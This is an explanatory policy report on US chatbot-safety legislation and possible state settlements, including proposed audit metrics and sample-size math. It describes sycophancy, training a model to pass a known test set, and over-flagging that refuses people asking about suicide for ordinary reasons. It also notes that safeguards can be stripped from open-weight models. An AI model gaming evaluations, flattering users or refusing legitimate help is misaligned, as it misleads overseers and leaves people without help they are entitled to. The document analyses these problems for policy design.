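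In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and three related bills. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot. Blumenthal then asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote. The Senate passed a similar bill by 91 to 3 in 2024, so floor time may be a bigger obstacle than support. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers call the duty of care a red line.

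Forty-five attorneys general endorsed the Senate version of KOSA in November. They argued that the Meta settlement can't protect children across the whole industry and will eventually expire (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort*, 2026). Their letter eases the worry that Meta's conditional payments would turn the states against a federal law. But they gave up little by signing it, because the bill would leave them free to seek money from TikTok and YouTube.

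KOSA would do little about chatbots, so senators have written separate bills. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the bill's targets. In July Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The attorneys general had asked the companies for much the same thing.

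These bills mostly protect children. The December letter was also about adults, but Congress has shown much less interest in chatbots that flatter them.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC could act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, so it did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The orders can still lead to a lawsuit or a rule, but the agency does not appear to have published any findings.

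The FTC's most prominent step since then could weaken state AI laws. In July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy, under which federal law can override a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC is probably right about the statement itself, since a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, but a court could still find that reading persuasive. The theory fits chatbot laws poorly. The executive order had asked the FTC to deal with state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, whereas a rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is software requires a truthful answer.

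### What state chatbot laws already require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first state laws on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, and excludes simpler products such as customer-service bots. Several of its terms resemble the attorneys general's demands:

| What the attorneys general asked for | What SB 243 requires |
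|---|---|
| Warnings to users | A notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think it human, and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| No encouragement of self-harm | A published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services |
| Conversations suited to a child's age | Steps to keep sexually explicit images from known minors, who must also get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours |
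| Public incident reports | Yearly reports to the state's suicide prevention office, starting in July 2027, on crisis referrals and safety procedures |
| Safety tests before release, outside safety audits, recalls and named executives | Nothing comparable |

The law therefore covers the half of the list of demands that costs companies less to meet. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which the attorneys general had not asked for. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors off many companion chatbots.

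New York already required similar reminders and a suicide-prevention procedure, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that only its attorney general can seek. In June 2026 its legislature voted to ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, but the bill still needed the governor's signature. It would let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

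The definition of a companion chatbot can matter more than the penalty. A law limited to products sold as companions would cover Character.AI but might miss ChatGPT, even though most of the states' lawsuits are about ChatGPT. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies were trying to word state bills to exempt some of their key products.

### One rule or fifty

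OpenAI responded to the October lawsuits by saying that policies should cover the whole industry. A company facing such lawsuits has good reasons to want a uniform rule. The rule would bind competitors that no state has sued and replace many sets of requirements with one. If it preempted state law, it could also remove the threat of penalties in dozens of courts. Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation partly for similar reasons. But Levy quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the company wants to work with the states on these policies, so the statement wasn't a request for Congress to override them.

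The argument against fifty different rules is partly about cost. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose's employer, the think tank ITIF, gets some of its funding from technology companies, but the problem is real. If New York's ban takes effect, a company will need to know a user's age and location to decide whether to send a break reminder or refuse service. OpenAI can afford that, but a small developer might leave some states. Most bills never pass, though, so there are far fewer than 100 actual laws.

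A federal rule would also protect children in states that have passed nothing, but a minimum that states could add to would do that too. As with privacy, only a ceiling, which states could not exceed, would give companies the uniformity they want, and a ceiling is risky for a product that changes every few months. Congress has been debating KOSA since 2022. If it passed a chatbot standard in 2027 that missed a serious harm, states would have to wait for Congress to amend it.

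Federal law could also help companies in court without preempting state law. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argues that the KIDS Act would shield social media companies because it doesn't require them to design safe products. A company could tell a jury that it had the "reasonable policies" Congress asked for. That might weaken a claim that the product itself was unfair or defective, though it wouldn't excuse a false advertisement.

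If Congress blocked state suits, families might struggle to replace them with their own, because many apps' terms of service send disputes to private arbitration. At a Senate hearing in November about the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Attorneys general can still go to court because they never agreed to those terms.

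On balance, a federal minimum is the better choice for chatbots. The research on what harms users is too new for Congress to set one permanent standard, and the companies with the most users can best afford to comply with fifty sets of rules.

### What could pass, and when

The current Congress has only weeks left, and the annual defense bill is its best remaining chance to act. The Senate's version would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, but that provision isn't aimed at chatbots' effects on mental health.

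Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely, but President Trump can veto a bill that he thinks preempts too little. A compromise would probably combine child-safety rules with preemption limited to the development of the most advanced models. FOSTA and the TRACED Act passed partly because they were narrow and left state power intact, and such a bill would only partly meet those conditions.

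Even under a federal minimum, judges would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, if Congress required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, a state law requiring users to show a driver's license would keep more children out but would also make every adult user hand over an identity document.

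## What would chatbot safety requirements look like if they came from a settlement?

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have settled a psychological-harm case against a chatbot company. The lawsuits give few details of the changes the states want, so anyone predicting a settlement's terms has to work from older settlements, state laws and the letter that attorneys general sent to thirteen companies in December 2025.

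Companies sometimes change their products without a settlement. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions after talking with Sam Altman about harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But a company can reverse a voluntary change, and a consent judgment would prevent that.

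### Terms with a precedent

The Meta judgment is the obvious model. On the day Meta settled, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The table starts with the terms that would be easiest to apply to chatbots.

| Likely term | Closest precedent | How well it fits chatbots |
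|---|---|---|
| Truthful safety claims | Meta judgment | Very well, since the rule is about advertising |
| Teen settings and parental controls | Meta judgment | Well, since OpenAI already offers some |
| Independent auditor | Meta judgment and opioid distributors' agreement | Fairly well, but the auditor would need some access to private conversations |
| Age assurance | Meta judgment and New York's rules on social media feeds | Fairly well, at some cost to privacy |
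| Crisis referral | California and New York chatbot laws | The duty fits, but the laws set no required success rate |
| Incident reports | Data-breach laws | Less well, because psychological harm is harder to identify than a breach |

Arizona's complaint suggests which safety claims a settlement with OpenAI would cover. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the state accuses the company of false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings. OpenAI could probably keep making claims about all four subjects in its advertising if it had test results to support each claim before making it.

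Parental controls would cost OpenAI little, but copying Meta's night block exactly would be a mistake. A teenager thinking about suicide at 2 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to, so a chatbot with a night block should still offer crisis help.

Settings for teenagers also don't protect younger children. Nearly 40% of parents with children aged 5 to 8 say their child has used AI, according to *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2025). A settlement would therefore need a way to recognize users under 13.

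The states have already set numerical limits on errors in age checks. Under the Meta judgment, commercial age checks may mistake at most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. New York's limits, which take effect in January 2027, range from 0.1% for children 7 and under to 15% for 17-year-olds. A chatbot company would probably ask for a COPPA release like Meta's before training its own model to spot young children.

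The request for incident reports would need the most rewriting. The attorneys general asked companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity breaches, Storyboard18 reported. A company that investigates a breach can usually find out what data it lost, but it can't tell whether a user who stopped logging in has recovered or died. A workable rule would depend on what the company can see, such as a family's complaint, a police request or a conversation flagged by its software. The states might also want a shared database of incidents, though judging by the opioid clearinghouse, it could take years to build.

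### Terms without a close precedent

According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the December letter called for "reasonable and appropriate safety tests". A company could argue that almost any test meets that description. The nearest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's 2025 commitment to Delaware and California that a committee of its nonprofit can stop a release.

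A settlement would probably require the company to test each model for sycophancy and delusional output and show the auditor the results before launch. It probably wouldn't require the states' permission to launch, since attorneys general don't have the staff to approve AI models. The October plaintiffs have also asked for limits on advanced AI testing, but they may give those up in return for tests before release.

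The complaints offer some support for limits on simulated affection. Arizona treats human-like behavior and sycophancy as hidden "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that steer choices, and alleges that OpenAI used them to make users dependent. Montana cites a state privacy law that bars companies from using design features to significantly extend a minor's use without consent. Both arguments are strongest for minors. An adult may pay for an AI companion knowing what it is, and a court would be wary of banning affectionate words between them. A likely compromise would bar a chatbot from telling a minor that it is human, that it is in love, or that the minor hurts it by leaving.

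The attorneys general also wanted recall procedures with "provable track records of success", in Fox Rothschild's summary. Probably few companies have such a record, although OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update within days. A settlement could help a company build one by requiring a yearly drill in which it moves all its users to an earlier model within, say, 24 hours.

An earlier model isn't always safer. OpenAI's October 2025 update handled difficult conversations about suicide better than the version it replaced. So a recall should bring back the last model that passed the required tests, even if that isn't the version just before the recalled one.

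### Turning a duty into a test

Courts generally punish a company for contempt only if their order made clear what the company had to do. A requirement to "respond safely to suicidal users" is too vague, so the settlement would have to specify what to measure, how to measure it, and what happens if the company fails. The table does this for three duties, using illustrative thresholds and deadlines.

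| | Crisis detection | Sycophancy | Simulated affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of conversations in which the chatbot misses clear signs of suicidal intent | Share of disputes in which it sides with whoever is telling the story | Share of conversations in which it claims to be human or pressures a minor to stay |
| Test set | Conversations written by clinicians, some with signs that appear only after hours of chat | Personal disputes, each told once from either side | Chats from test accounts registered to 14-year-olds, in which the user asks if the chatbot is real or says goodbye |
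| Threshold | Below 1% | Below 10% | Below 1% |
| Tester | An accredited outside laboratory | An accredited outside laboratory | The auditor, using adult testers |
| Remedy | Fix and retest within 30 days, or return to the last model that passed | Publish the result and correct the problem in the next release | Turn off the failing character or feature for minors |

The Meta judgment supports the choice of tester because it requires an accredited third party to test each of Meta's age-assurance methods every year. The test accounts follow the method ParentsTogether Action used on Character.AI.

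In the sycophancy test, a tester might use a disagreement between two roommates about whether one of them should pay for a broken lamp. The tester describes the argument while posing as the first roommate and asks who is right, then opens a new conversation and presents the same facts while posing as the second roommate. The chatbot fails if it tells each of them "you're right." The test doesn't require anyone to decide who should pay, so it doesn't favor an opinion, and a court may find it easier to reconcile with the First Amendment.

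Delusional output is harder to test because the attorneys general's definition covers almost any false or misleading statement. A narrower test could use a simulated user who slowly becomes convinced of something false, such as that the neighbors are sending messages through the television. The tester would count the replies that confirm the belief.

### How many test conversations are enough?

Suppose a tester runs n conversations with clear signs of suicidal intent and the chatbot responds properly in all of them. It may still have been lucky. If its true miss rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

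(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is roughly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean conversations the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Good chatbots would often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 conversations without a miss only 22% of the time. A longer test could allow up to 12 misses in 2,000 conversations, and the tester could still conclude from a pass that the rate was below 1%. The same chatbot would pass that test about 79% of the time.

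The conversations also have to differ enough to count as separate tests. A tester would learn little more from 300 rewordings of ten scripts than from the ten scripts. If the states wanted the same assurance for teenagers and adults, in both English and Spanish, they would need four sets of 300 conversations.

A 1% miss rate could still affect many people. By OpenAI's October 2025 figures, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot missed the signs for 1% of them, it would fail

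1.2 million × 0.01 = 12,000

people a week. The 1.2 million figure is more than a year old, and most of these failures would not lead to a death. But the number is large enough that a state might reasonably ask for a stricter limit.

The difficulty of the conversations matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI's updated model failed 9% of the time on conversations the company had chosen for their difficulty. At that rate, it would have practically no chance of completing 300 without a failure, though it might do much better on typical ones. A settlement that set the 1% limit without specifying how hard the conversations must be would let the company pass by writing easier ones.

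### What evaluations can already measure

Researchers can already count many kinds of bad replies. An auditor could use an AI model to search real conversations for signs of delusion, much as Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude did, and have clinicians review a sample of the results. The auditor could also compare a chatbot's answers about personal disputes with people's answers, as sycophancy researchers have done. Outside laboratories can measure how often an age check misclassifies people in a particular age group.

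These methods measure a chatbot's behavior but not its effect on the user's health. A settlement could therefore set firm limits on certain replies now, but finding out whether they helped anyone would take separate research. Arturo Béjar sees the same gap in the Meta settlement.

### Problems with a ten-year order

The Meta judgment lasts ten years, with five years of audits. A chatbot company that released a new model every month would release 120 in ten years, and five annual audits would test only five of them. A chatbot settlement would have to require tests for each major release instead of once a year.

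The thresholds would also need to change as the technology improves. The court can modify the Meta judgment. Meta must also use its best efforts to build a model for detecting under-13s with a false-positive rate no higher than that of the best comparable commercial method, according to ComplexDiscovery. A chatbot settlement could similarly require a company to match the best of its large competitors on crisis detection. This standard would be weak if all those competitors performed badly, so the settlement should also set a fixed limit.

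**Training to the test.** If a company knows the 300 conversations in advance, it can train its model to pass them without making it safer. The opioid settlement dealt with a similar problem by forbidding distributors to tell pharmacies what their order limits were. A tester could keep its conversations secret until each round ends, then publish them so the company can learn from its mistakes, and write new ones for the next round. If a model missed 0.5% of crises in the published set but 6% in a new one, the company probably trained it to pass the published set.

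**Too much caution.** A company that pays only for missed crises has an incentive to flag too many conversations. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly detected a crisis each week in 1% of the roughly 799 million users who showed no signs of one in October 2025. About 8 million people would get a crisis response they didn't need, nearly seven for every person who showed real signs. A hotline number at the bottom of a reply would do most of them little harm. But if the chatbot ended the conversation or alerted a parent, someone grieving for a friend could lose a source of help and might not ask again. The opioid distributors' order limits had a similar effect on some patients. A chatbot settlement should therefore also limit how often the chatbot refuses to help people who ask about suicide for ordinary reasons.

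**Privacy.** Software that estimates age from a face gives a range, so a user who seems to be between 15 and 19 may have to prove their age with an ID. ComplexDiscovery cites a 2025 breach at a company working for Discord, a chat service, that may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. It also quotes Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who warns that such software is more likely to misjudge people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. Meta's judgment requires prompt deletion of most of the data, which reduces the risk from a breach but doesn't help people the software misjudges.

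Chatbot companies also hold their users' conversations. Character.AI planned to auction its platform on December 1, 2026, along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the sale had no safeguards for these users, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The case is a good argument for settlement terms that bind any buyer and require old conversations to be deleted, because a company may not survive until the end of a ten-year judgment.

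**Products outside the settlement.** The December letter went to smaller companion apps such as Chai AI and Nomi AI as well as to Google and Microsoft. Small companies may not be able to afford an auditor, and states would collect little by suing them. One way to reach these companies is through app stores, which states could ask for an agreement on chatbot safety tests like the one California reached in 2012 on privacy policies.

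People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Developers can test a model before releasing it, but afterwards anyone with enough technical skill can remove its safeguards. A settlement could cover a company that offers such a model to the public as a service, but it couldn't realistically cover a teenager who runs one at home.

### Three possible outcomes

**Separate company settlements** require the least agreement. OpenAI could settle with one state, or with the eight that sued in October, if it lost an early verdict or feared losing one. Zweifel-Keegan thinks those states filed individually because they wanted to try their cases before local juries. Their complaints are so alike that their settlements would probably be similar.

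These settlements would become a national standard for ChatGPT only if OpenAI applied the terms everywhere. They also wouldn't resolve the other lawsuits against the company, which include dozens of private suits and one by the Canadian province of British Columbia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. OpenAI may therefore offer the states less than it would for a deal that resolved all the suits.

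**An industry agreement with parity clauses** would need pressure on several companies at once. OpenAI might welcome one, but its rivals have little reason to accept costly limits while nearly all the state suits are against OpenAI. They might have more reason if the multistate investigation behind New York's June subpoena widened, or if states sued Google and Meta over their chatbots.

Texas's separate deal with Meta shows how a parity clause might work. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta will pay the state $1.05 billion, or about 27% more ($1.335 billion) if YouTube and TikTok accept the same terms. If OpenAI agreed to pay a state $100 million on the same basis, it would pay about $27 million more once the rivals named in the deal accepted the same terms.

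The parties would have to decide which rivals to name. If the bonus depended on all thirteen companies that received the December letter joining, even the smallest could block it by refusing. If it depended on only two or three, the companion apps with the most troubling designs might stay out of the settlement. The list would also need a rule for adding new companies, because the chatbot that is most popular in 2030 may not exist yet.

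**A federal statute** is the only one of the three outcomes that could bind every company offering a chatbot in the United States. As with FOSTA and the TRACED Act, passing one would probably require a narrow bill that the largest companies supported and an agreement on what states could still do. A settlement could make such a bill easier to pass by showing that an outside laboratory can test chatbots for missed crises at a reasonable cost.

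Congress would be unwise to put a 1% miss rate in the law, since amending the law might take years. It could instead tell a federal agency to set and update the limits. Such a law would most likely cover minors first, as the current bills do. Separate settlements will probably come sooner, but they could also take years. The states settled with Meta about five years after they began investigating it.
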